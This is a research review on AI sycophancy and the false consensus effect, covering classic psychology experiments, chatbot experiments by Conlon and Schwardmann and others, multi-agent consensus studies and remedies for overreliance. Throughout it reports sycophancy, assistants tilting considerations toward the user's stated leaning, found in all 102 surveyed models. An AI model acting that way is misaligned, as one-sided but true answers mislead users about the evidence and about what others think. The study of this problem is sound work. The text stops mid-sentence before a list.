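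The clearest finding across the studies is that what an assistant includes and leaves out matters more than how nicely it speaks. In the studies of conflict, changing the tone made no difference. In the political experiments, one-sided facts had more effect than validation. In the 30 tasks, the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. An assistant could therefore sound neutral, state only true things and still reinforce a one-sided view.

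### Whether people want more flattery

If users reward companies for sycophancy, assistants could become more sycophantic over time, and today's results would understate the danger. Cheng and colleagues think this is likely. Their participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to the AI that gave them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

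Conlon and Schwardmann found instead that participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. They rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. All three differences are tiny, but none suggests that participants wanted more flattery.

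These findings are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. A chatbot that sides with the user is more pleasant than one that criticises them, but the ordinary chatbot already sided with users most of the time, and making it more agreeable left less room for useful information. The tasks also differed. Many of the 30 decisions paid more for a good answer, while someone describing a painful argument may mainly want support. That would fit Ibrahim and colleagues' study, in which just over half of the participants chose the sycophantic AI for personal conversations.

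To see how sycophantic companies' models are, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

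The survey covers only each model's first reply to messages about economic decisions. A model that is even-handed about savings accounts could still take the user's side in a quarrel, or give way after ten turns of complaint. Within the survey's scope, companies do not seem to be making their models more sycophantic, although they could easily do so, since one added sentence of instructions removed the convergence in the experiment.

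## Why people overestimate how many others agree with them

People usually have some idea of how common their opinions are, even if they have never seen a survey. Those who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 review that combined 115 tests of this tendency and found a moderate effect overall. The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but psychologists disagree about whether either group has reasoned badly.

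### The Stanford experiments

In their first study, Ross and colleagues gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a film crew has recorded a shopper praising a supermarket and asks to use the footage in a television advertisement. The other stories involved voting for individual or group term papers, paying or contesting a speeding ticket that contained mistakes, and voting on funding for space exploration. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice.

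| Option | Students who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write an individual paper | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote against the space funding | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

The effect appeared in all four stories, with gaps of 9 to 22 percentage points. The minority overestimated support for their own side in every story, but the majority did so in only one. The largest overestimate came from the 20% who preferred group papers, who thought that 54% of their peers would agree. The 60% who would vote for the space funding were almost exactly right, estimating their own share at 61%.

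In another study, 80 students described themselves on 34 items and estimated what percentage of college students were the same. On 32 of the items, students who fit a description thought it was more common than students who didn't. For example, students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students did too, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. For everyday activities such as playing tennis, the two groups' estimates did not reliably differ.

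Imaginary choices have no real consequences, so Ross and colleagues also asked 80 students to do something embarrassing. An experimenter asked them to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a large sign that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent" and record how people reacted. They could refuse and still receive their course credit. Overall, 60% agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would agree. Those who agreed were therefore nearly right, and most of the error came from those who refused. Another 104 students who only imagined the request gave very similar estimates, 61% and 30%.

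### Proposed causes

One likely cause is that people mostly meet others like themselves. A churchgoer who estimates how many people attend church may think of friends from the congregation. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people about ten characteristics, including smoking and religious belief, and had them estimate how common each was among the people they knew and in the United States. The gaps in their estimates for the country correlated strongly (0.89) with the gaps in their estimates for their own social circles. Zubrod and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people who saw a news feed full of opinions like their own overestimated public support for those opinions.

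Ross and colleagues suggest that people more easily remember or imagine the behaviour they would choose themselves, and mistake this ease for a sign that the behaviour is common. Even people with identical friends could therefore differ in how common they think a behaviour is.

Memory can also distort the measurement. Suppose that half of everyone's acquaintances smoke, and that people recall only 80% of whichever group a researcher asks about. They would say that 40% of people smoke if asked about smokers, but that 40% do not smoke if asked about non-smokers, which implies that 60% smoke. Each group would seem to underestimate its own numbers if the researcher asked it about itself, but would show the false consensus effect if asked about the other group, even though everyone has the same share of smokers among their acquaintances. Galesic and colleagues found that the effect did switch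 direction with the form of the question for several of the characteristics they studied. However, most studies ask everyone the same question, so this kind of forgetting would not on its own create the gaps they find between groups.

People may also interpret the question differently. Asked whether they would lend money to a friend, one person may picture $20 for lunch and another $5,000 for a failing business. The first says yes, the second says no, and each expects most people to agree with them. Both could be right about the situation they pictured. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the effect tends to be larger on questions that leave more room for interpretation. Even the students who faced the real sign had to imagine how passers-by would react. Those who expected ridicule had reason both to refuse and to think others would refuse.

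Finally, people may overestimate agreement because they want support for their choices, which feel more sensible if others would make them too. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, cite research in which threats to self-esteem strengthened the effect. But the effect does not seem to require a wish to look good, since it did not shrink when they adjusted for how socially desirable participants thought it was to agree with each of 40 statements.

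All of these explanations assume that people's own views shape their estimates, but people may also adopt views that they think are popular. In *The false consensus effect: projection or conformity?*, a research project at Stanford, changing what participants believed about other people's attitudes changed their own attitudes. Data that followed people over time also showed that beliefs about others' attitudes influenced people's own, but showed no influence in the other direction. However, Krueger and Clement mention a study in which patients whose kidney transplants had succeeded estimated a higher success rate than patients whose transplants had failed. Conformity can't explain this difference because patients can't make a transplant succeed just by believing that success is common.

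### Dawes's objection

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that good reasoning should produce a gap between the two groups' estimates. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument with a bag of blue and red chips in unknown proportions. One person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one. If neither knows what the other drew, the first should estimate a higher share of blue chips than the second. A person's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the population.

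The size of the gap depends on what people believed beforehand. Let *p* be the share of the population that would say yes, and suppose that someone starts with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This is called a uniform prior, and its average is 1/2. The person then finds that they would say yes themselves. That is nine times as likely if *p* is 0.9 as if it is 0.1, so each value of *p* should now count in proportion to *p*. The new probability density is 2*p*, where the 2 makes the total probability equal 1. The best estimate is the average of *p* under this density:

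∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

For someone who says no, the density is 2(1 − *p*), and the average is 1/3. Both results are cases of Laplace's rule, which says that after *k* yes answers from *n* randomly chosen people, the best estimate is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

With one answer, this gives 2/3 for a yes and 1/3 for a no. Two rational people who made opposite choices and know nothing else should give estimates 33 percentage points apart. The estimates of the students who faced the sign differed by 29 points, and the average gap across the four stories was 17. The gap alone therefore does not show a bias, though it does not prove that the students reasoned well either, because real students know something about their peers and should rely less on their own choice.

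Dawes argues that even a single observation should change an estimate, because if it should not, then neither should the next one, and a sample of 100,000 would be worthless too. People do not select themselves at random, but Dawes asks why a student's own choice should be any less informative about Stanford students than the choice of the student who took part just before.

Using one's own answer also improves accuracy when one side has a clear majority. Suppose 70% of people would say yes. If everyone follows Laplace's rule, the 70% who say yes estimate 67% and are wrong by about 3 points, while the 30% who say no estimate 33% and are wrong by about 37. The average error is 13 points, compared with 20 if everyone had guessed 50%. On an evenly split question, the rule does worse than guessing 50%, because everyone is wrong by 17 points.

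Dawes also reports evidence that people benefit from this kind of inference. Students in Oregon predicted how most Berkeley students had answered questions from a personality test. Their predictions were quite accurate when they expected the majority to share their own answer, but had no accuracy when they expected it to differ.

### The test for a truly false consensus

Dawes accepted that people could give their own choice too much weight, and Krueger and Clement set out to show that they do, using experiments in which people had other evidence. If people treat their own choice as one observation among many, it should matter less as they learn about others' choices. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) draw the same distinction in economics, where "projection" from oneself to others can be a rational or an irrational inference.

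In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many American adults would agree. For every statement, those who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who did not. Individual students also tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to the others. This correlation was modest, averaging 0.16, but it would average zero if people gave their own answers the right weight. The tendency was no weaker among students who had read a warning about the bias, or who saw the true percentage after each estimate. Students with unusual answers relied on them as much as students with typical answers did, which suggests that people don't know how representative they are.

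In the second experiment, a more direct test, 97 students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then saw an answer that supposedly came from another student chosen at random. Students who agreed but saw a disagreement had the same evidence, one yes and one no, as students who disagreed but saw an agreement, so both groups should have given the same estimate of how many people would agree. Instead, the first group estimated 58.9% and the second 47.2%. Across all participants, their own answer made a difference of about 21 percentage points to the estimate, and the other student's answer about 10.

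One possible defence is that people know whether they answered sincerely but can't tell whether a stranger did. That could justify giving the stranger's answer somewhat less weight, but it is hard to see why it should get less than half as much.

In the third experiment, 222 students imagined being in the original sign study and estimated how many students had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one, three and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. If someone knows the choices of *n* other people, Laplace's rule implies that their own choice should change the estimate by 1 ÷ (*n* + 3). The table compares this figure with the gap between the estimates of students who would have worn the sign and those who would not.

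| Other people's choices known | Gap expected from Laplace's rule | Gap observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

Students gave their own choice less weight than the rule would allow when they had no other information, but more than three times the weight it would allow when they had 20 other choices to consider. The gap should have almost disappeared with the added information, but it barely changed.

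It is less clear that self-importance was the reason. After hearing that all 20 students had agreed, those who would have agreed estimated that 67% of students would do so, and those who would have refused estimated 52%, when the rule gives 96% and 91%. Both groups made far too little use of what they had heard. Another 97 students made a smaller mistake of the same kind when they estimated the share of blue chips in an urn. After 20 blue chips in a row, they estimated 84%, when the rule gives 95%. The gap between the two groups may have lasted mainly because they paid little attention to other people's choices, or did not believe that 20 students met by chance would all have agreed to something so embarrassing.

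### Experiments with real choices and payment

Economists doubted these results because the participants earned nothing for accuracy and the information about other people was made up. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) changed both. In each session, 16 people made real choices, such as whether to be paid that day or a month later with 10% interest. In half of the rounds, they saw what four random participants had chosen, then earned money for correctly estimating the choices of the other eleven. They gave their own choice less weight than the choices they had seen, the opposite of a truly false consensus effect.

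In a follow-up, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) tested whether this depended on how easily people could get the information. They put 128 students in Bonn into groups of four and gave each student €10. Each student decided whether to start a lottery that took €2 from every group member and paid €10 to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 students in the other groups had started one, and earned €15 if they were exactly right.

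Some students learned how many lotteries their group had started. Others saw only their own payoff but could work out the number from it. A payoff of €16, for example, was possible only if the group had started exactly two lotteries. Either way, all four members of a group had the same evidence, so those who had started a lottery should have given the same estimates as those who had not.

Among students who learned directly how many members of their group had started a lottery, nine groups were mixed, with some members who had started one and some who had not. In seven of these groups, those who had started a lottery gave lower estimates than those who had not, and only one group showed a truly false consensus. The reversal makes sense if students looked mainly at the other members of their group. In a group of four with two lotteries, a student who had started one saw that one of the other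 three had done so, while a student who had not saw that two had. Among students who had to work the number out, all ten mixed groups showed a truly false consensus. The number of lotteries in their group had no detectable effect on their estimates, which suggests that most of them never worked it out.

Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people neglect information that takes effort to find, and that they do not think their own choices are special. The effort of finding information can't fully explain Krueger and Clement's results, because their participants received information about the 20 students in plain words and still made little use of it. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once, including whether the choices were real and whether participants had reason to believe what they heard about other people.

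Payment alone does not remove the ordinary gap. The social psychologist Brett Pelham describes a study of game-show contestants who showed it with money at stake. In Bonn, a third set of students was offered €5 for correctly estimating their own group's choices before learning about them, and they also showed a clear gap. This fits Dawes's argument that people who want to be accurate should use their own choice when they have little else to go on. After seeing the true number, all 13 students who had guessed too low raised their estimates, and all eight who had guessed too high lowered theirs.

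Dawes's argument therefore explains much of the original effect, and the strongest evidence of error comes from cases where people neglected better information they had. Such neglect is probably common outside the laboratory, because people rarely see a random sample of opinions.

### Agreement that comes from one source

People who know exactly how many others agree can still misjudge how strong that agreement is as evidence. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. A second group read the same mix, except that all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

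A reader's confidence should depend heavily on how many independent experts support each side. Suppose that each expert is right 70% of the time and that both outcomes seem equally likely at first. One expert on each side leaves the probability of either outcome at 50%. Four independent experts against one raise the probability that the four are right to about 93%. If four articles on one side all repeat the same expert, there is still only one expert on each side, and the probability should stay at 50%.

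Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher the first two groups' average ratings were than the third group's, in this experiment and in four later ones that each had 240 people.

| Material | Four different sources | One repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax plan | +12 | +11 |
| Articles on Japan's economy, sources recalled before rating | +14 | +11 |
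| Articles on Japan's economy, only people who had called independent sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, the repeated source raised confidence almost as much as the independent ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants could identify the sources well above chance, so they had not simply missed the repetition. Recalling the sources before giving a rating did not remove the effect, although participants discounted the repeated source somewhat in an analysis that excluded the most extreme ratings.

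Trusting a repeated source can be reasonable, because an economist quoted by four journalists may be well respected. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in the second experiment because students are less able to judge an expert. All the positive essays also contained the same six facts, so people who read four of them learned no more than people who read one. Still, four students might have picked the same source because it was the most convincing.

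In the fourth experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles that agree more believable if each cited its own source or if they shared one. Half preferred independent sources, 16% preferred a shared source and 33% saw no difference. Even those who preferred independent sources did not discount the repeated source significantly. But there were few of them in each group, and the 6-point difference in the table is compatible with anything from no discount to one of about 15 points.

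The bear experiment shows that people can discount repetition. When four articles cited the same student's sighting, readers were hardly more confident than when one did. Repetition is probably easier to discount for a sighting than for an economic forecast, because each writer who repeats a forecast might have added their own judgment.

The false consensus effect concerns how many people hold a view, whereas these experiments concern how strongly their agreement supports it. The participants could count the articles on each side, so they did not need to guess from their own opinion. Correcting one error would not correct the other, because someone could learn from an accurate poll how many people believe a rumour without learning whether they all heard it from the same person. Yousif and colleagues mention a study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80% of which relied on a single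 writer for their claims about polar bears. A reader could count those blogs correctly and still greatly overestimate the evidence for those claims.

Both errors can occur together. Someone who asks four friends about a new tax may hear four objections, because friends tend to think alike and may all have read the same newspaper column. The friends are a poor sample of the public, so their agreement makes the tax seem less popular than it is. It also makes the case against the tax seem stronger than it is, since all four objections may rest on one columnist's argument.

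## How AI affects beliefs about what other people think

Developers train chatbots on text by millions of writers, so someone who asks a chatbot about a new tax may feel they have heard from far more people than if they had asked four friends. If the chatbot agrees with them, they may conclude that most people would. An agreeable chatbot could therefore increase the false consensus effect without changing users' own opinions.

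### From one reply to a belief about everyone

A user might infer that other people agree with them because the assistant does and it learned from what people write. Whether this inference is sound depends mostly on what the assistant would have told someone with the opposite view.

Suppose an assistant ignores users' opinions and agrees with a user 80% of the time when most people share the user's view, and 30% of the time when few do. A user who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should be 73% sure that most people share their view once the assistant agrees. Now suppose a sycophantic assistant agrees 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Its agreement should raise the user's estimate only from 50% to 51%, even if both assistants give identical replies.

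Laplace's rule, which appeared earlier with Dawes's argument, illustrates how this could change the false consensus effect. Suppose one person says yes, another says no, and neither knows anything else about the public. Under the rule, the first estimates that 67% of people would say yes, and the second estimates 33%. Each then consults an assistant and counts its answer as one more person's.

| What the assistant does | Estimate by the person who said yes | Estimate by the person who said no | Gap |
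|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no assistant) | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Answers yes to both | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Agrees with each of them | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer narrows the gap between what people think others believe and what others actually believe, even if that answer is unpopular. The gap widens if the assistant mirrors its users, unless they realise it is mirroring them and ignore it.

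Inferring what most people think from an assistant's answers has other weak points. Training text overrepresents people who write a lot. Developers then adjust models, partly towards answers that raters prefer. An assistant may also agree with a claim because it is true, not because it is popular. For example, a good assistant will probably agree with the right answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, although most people first think of the wrong one.

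### Paid estimates of other people's choices

The most direct evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's 30-task experiment, in which an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. After each choice, participants estimated how many of the others had chosen above a set threshold, such as sending a stranger more than $1.50. The researchers picked one estimate per person at random and paid 25 cents if it was within five percentage points of the truth.

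People who had first leaned towards a high choice gave higher estimates than those who had leaned towards a low one. This is in effect the false consensus gap, although Conlon and Schwardmann do not present their work as a study of false consensus and mention the result only in a footnote. Grouping people by their first leaning helps because the chat could change their final choices but not a leaning they had already stated. The table gives the gap in standard deviations.

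| Analysis | Gap with no chat | Change with ordinary chatbot | Change with more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for task and participant | About 0.56 | −0.112 | −0.004 |
| Unadjusted | 0.55 | −0.068 | −0.020 |

In the adjusted analysis, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The unadjusted estimate is smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two chatbots is also significant only after adjustment (p = .027, compared with .228). Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, both analyses estimate the same effect, and the gap probably shrank by about 0.07 to 0.11.

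Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants treated the ordinary chat as informative about other people's choices. A simpler explanation is that participants may have learned nothing about other people, but changed their own minds and kept assuming that others were like them. With no chatbot, the gap in estimates was about 52% as large as the gap in choices (0.57 and 1.09 in the adjusted analysis). The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.21. If the gap in estimates had narrowed by 52% as much, it would have shrunk by 0.11, which is almost exactly what happened.

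The more sycophantic chatbot is the better test of whether people take a chatbot's agreement as a sign that others agree with them. It made people on each side more confident in their leaning, but the gap between the two sides' estimates of what others think barely changed. If people had taken its support as a sign of public support, that gap should have widened. The margin of error allows for a widening of about 0.07 standard deviations, so a small effect is still possible. The decisions were also about things like savings and counting jobs, and people may care more about having others agree with them in a political or family dispute.

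The gap between the two groups' estimates can shrink even as both estimates become less accurate. Suppose 40% of people choose the high option, and the two groups estimate 60% and 45%. If a chatbot moves them to 62% and 52%, the gap falls from 15 points to 10, but both groups are further from the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann needed the true percentages to award the bonus, so they could use their data to check whether accuracy improved.

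### Several assistants that agree

Some products now put several AI agents in one conversation, which can look more like a crowd than a single agent does. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents. Participants rated their opinion and confidence at the start and around each of four rounds of chat.

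In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agents supported the participant and one opposed them. A third group began with the same split, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On the factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. Midway through, they were also more confident than people who faced a single dissenter, by 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations, which means a random person from the first group would be more confident than one from the second about 70% of the time. When the agents changed their positions one by one, people's confidence rose later but also ended higher than in the single-dissenter group. Lee and Lee think gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

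The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their arguments. Three opposing agents produce more opposing arguments than one does, and participants may have responded to the arguments. A fairer comparison would give one agent all the arguments that were divided among the three. Lee and Lee also measured participants' own opinions on the topic, not how many other people they thought would agree.

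Even someone who responds sensibly to a majority should give this one little weight. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. That falls to 76% if the agents are duplicates half the time, and to 70% if they always are.

Copies of one model are close to the duplicate case, because they have the same training and so tend to share the same gaps and errors. When their answers differ, the cause is usually their instructions or the randomness in how models choose words. In this experiment the agreement was even weaker evidence, because the researchers had told each agent which side to take. Readers in the experiments by Yousif and colleagues had similar trouble discounting four articles that all cited the same expert.

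Asking models from different companies may not solve the problem if the user states an opinion first. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. Two people with opposing opinions could therefore consult the same three models, and each could easily get more points for their own view than against it from all three.

Some participants dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and thought the lone dissenter was more independent. Others suspected coordination when the agents sounded scripted or changed sides without a reason, and these participants held more firmly to their original view.

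### Misreading which side the assistant takes

People who take an assistant's agreement as a sign that everyone agrees may also be wrong about whether the assistant agreed. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading an AI's reply to each. When asked which side the reply had taken, participants answered incorrectly in 712 cases, or 9.8%.

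Some replies left people to infer whether a claim was true. For a claim about the 2016 Olympics, for example, the AI might only name Rio de Janeiro as the host. But neither a hedged tone nor a lack of detail made people significantly more likely to misread a reply. People misread replies more often when they had been less sure of their own view. Confusion or inattention therefore seems a better explanation than wishful thinking, which one would expect to be most common among the people most committed to their views.

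Misreading the AI's position also makes people look more resistant to AI than they are. Wu and colleagues found that participants moved away from the side the AI had taken in 19.3% of cases, but away from the side they thought it had taken in 12.2%. Participants moved against the AI's real position in 75% of the cases where they misread it and 13% of those where they read it correctly. Many of the people who moved against it were apparently following what they thought the AI had said.

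The tenant with the stained carpet could therefore leave a balanced conversation believing that the chatbot was on their side. This would widen the false consensus gap only if people mistook disagreement for agreement more often than the reverse. The 9.8% figure combines both mistakes, so it doesn't show which is more common.

### Language models' own estimates of agreement

Instead of guessing how many people share their view, a user can ask an AI assistant. The reply may lean towards whatever the user has just said. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four language models the stories that Ross and colleagues had used with Stanford students. They told each model to answer as one of 40 invented undergraduates, half Korean and half American, and to estimate how many people would agree with its choice.

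When the models chose for themselves, they usually picked the same option almost every time. GPT-4, for instance, chose individual term papers in all 40 cases. This left few or no opposite choices to compare, so the researchers told each model which option it had chosen. The table shows how many points higher a model's estimate for an option was when it was told it had chosen that option.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Stanford students |
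|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket advertisement | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space funding | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

The last figure for the students comes from the original study. Choi and colleagues list 17.2 in its place, the students' average across all four stories. With the correction, 11 of the models' 16 gaps are smaller than the students' gap on the same story.

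All four models showed the effect on some stories, but it varied with the prompt. Adding an irrelevant passage raised LLaMA 2's gap on the supermarket story from 1 point to 37. Adding an argument against the assigned choice reversed the gap in all four models on that story. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Claude 3's gap on the same story from about 25 points to 7 but left GPT-4's almost unchanged. Results this sensitive to wording are weak evidence of any fixed tendency in a model. They suggest that a user who explains their view before asking how common it is may get a different figure from one who just asks.

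Training data may also contain the original stories and their results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows why this matters using Solomon Asch's experiment, which tested whether people will go along with a group that is plainly wrong about the length of a line. One model, gpt-oss-120B, never went along with the group when the prompt described an ordinary task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. So a model can reproduce a famous result without having the tendency that produced it in people. Bose did not complete a test of false consensus, so it is unknown how far this applies to the Stanford stories.

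The models in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer tests mostly examine a different question. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) concerns pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. In groups of AI agents, 80% privately opposed a policy, but their discussion made it look popular. Dissenting agents then estimated what share of the group privately opposed it. The average estimate was 66.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 49.4% for GPT-4o and 41.7% for Kimi-K2.7.

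These agents underestimated support for their own view, which is a different error from the false consensus effect. Their estimates were partly reasonable, since their main evidence was the misleading discussion. The figures for Kimi-K2.7 need checking, because the same table reports that only 0.1% of its agents put opposition below half, which is impossible with an average of 41.7%.

Two other projects extend this work. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents act on beliefs they wrongly attribute to the rest of their group. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds three of the Stanford questionnaires for AI agents, which would allow a direct comparison with newer models.

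Models can also be good at predicting second-order beliefs (beliefs about what other people think), as the title of *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (2026) indicates. But if most people underestimate support for a policy, a model could predict their estimates perfectly and still mislead a user who mistook its prediction for the actual level of support.

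### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people estimated, both before and after using an AI, how many others shared their view, though several experiments came close. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary moved towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who saw none.

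False consensus could easily arise from a search summary, because the summary appears to condense many sources into one view. But Xu and colleagues looked at readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies, not at their beliefs about what other people think. A reader's support for a policy could change without affecting how popular they think it is, or vice versa.

Studies of conversation leave the same gap. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) asked people for their opinion on a topic, their confidence and how familiar they were with the topic before they discussed it with a chatbot, then asked for their opinion again afterwards. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot opposed them, supported them or stayed balanced.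 Those with the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner. That might make partners less likely to voice disagreement, which would give people a misleading sample of opinion, but the study did not test this.

A direct test would use questions from a recent national survey, so that the true percentages are known. Participants would give their own opinion and estimate how many adults share it, with a reward for accurate estimates. Researchers would then randomly assign them to no chatbot, a chatbot that never learns their opinion, one that agrees with them, or one that disagrees. Afterwards, participants would give their opinion and estimate again. To study search, researchers could replace the chatbots with AI search summaries that argue for or against the participant's view.

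The agreeing chatbot should have two versions, one that gives reasons and one that only says it agrees. Reasons can change people's opinions, and people may then assume that others share their new opinion, as may have happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Agreement without reasons should change opinions less. If it still raised estimates of public support, people would probably be treating the chatbot as a sample of the public. Telling some participants that the chatbot agrees with everyone would show whether they can discount its agreement.

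Answering the first question could affect how people answer the second, because people like to be consistent. A randomly chosen half of the participants should therefore give an estimate only at the end. Researchers should report each side's error as well as the gap between the sides, because one can rise while the other falls.

To compare two conditions with an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.11 standard deviations in the gap, the experiment would need roughly 10,000 answers, or about 1,000 people answering ten questions each. If people's estimates before and after the chat had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the estimates made before it would cut the number of answers needed by about half.

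## What reduces misplaced reliance

Making users doubt everything an AI assistant produces can reduce overreliance without making them more accurate. To judge a remedy, researchers need to know how it affects people's use of right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Spotting errors or trusting less

Suppose a company's assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users accept 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. The company then tests two remedies, a warning that makes users more suspicious of every answer and a feature that helps them spot errors.

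| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance rate | User's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 78 |
| Warning | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 66 |
| Error-spotting feature | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 82 |

Both remedies cut the overreliance rate from 70% to 50%, but users end up with 12 fewer correct answers with the warning and 4 more with the feature. This is because only the feature improves discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With no remedy, users accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The warning lowers both rates by 20 points, to 70% and 50%, so the gap stays the same. The feature lowers only the acceptance rate for wrong answers, to 50%, which widens the gap to 40 points.

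Lowering trust can still help. The warning prevents users from accepting 4 wrong answers but makes them reject 16 right ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The warning would also raise the score if the assistant were wrong more than half the time. Making an assistant less friendly might have a similar effect, since Yazan and colleagues found that warmth increased agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

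### Deciding first, waiting and listing assumptions

Cognitive forcing can take several forms. If people decide before they see the AI's answer, they form an opinion it has not influenced, and any disagreement alerts them to a possible error. A dissenting AI agent can also create disagreement, although copies of one model add little independent evidence. Delaying the answer reduces the time people save by accepting it at once, but they can wait without thinking about the problem. Asking people to list the assumptions behind an answer directs their attention to assumptions that may be wrong.

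An experiment with 300 people supports having people decide before they see AI advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked participants to plan events such as a camping trip and randomly assigned some of them to receive AI advice. Receiving the advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. If people consult their own judgment only after reading the advice, the advice may therefore have already changed it.

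Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran the best-known early test of ways to reduce overreliance on AI in 2021, with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was smaller for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, the group that most needed help.

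Later evidence on deciding first is less encouraging. Radiologists who read a mammogram before seeing a wrong AI recommendation were almost as easy to mislead as those who saw the recommendation first. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people abandoned correct answers they had already given confidently. Deciding first can show people that they disagree with the AI, but they may still adopt its answer.

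Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for people reviewing longer AI work. Their 214 participants reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and the draft it had written from that plan. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the output was, completed any prompt they had been assigned, then rated the output again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted flawed output as overreliance.

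The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups:

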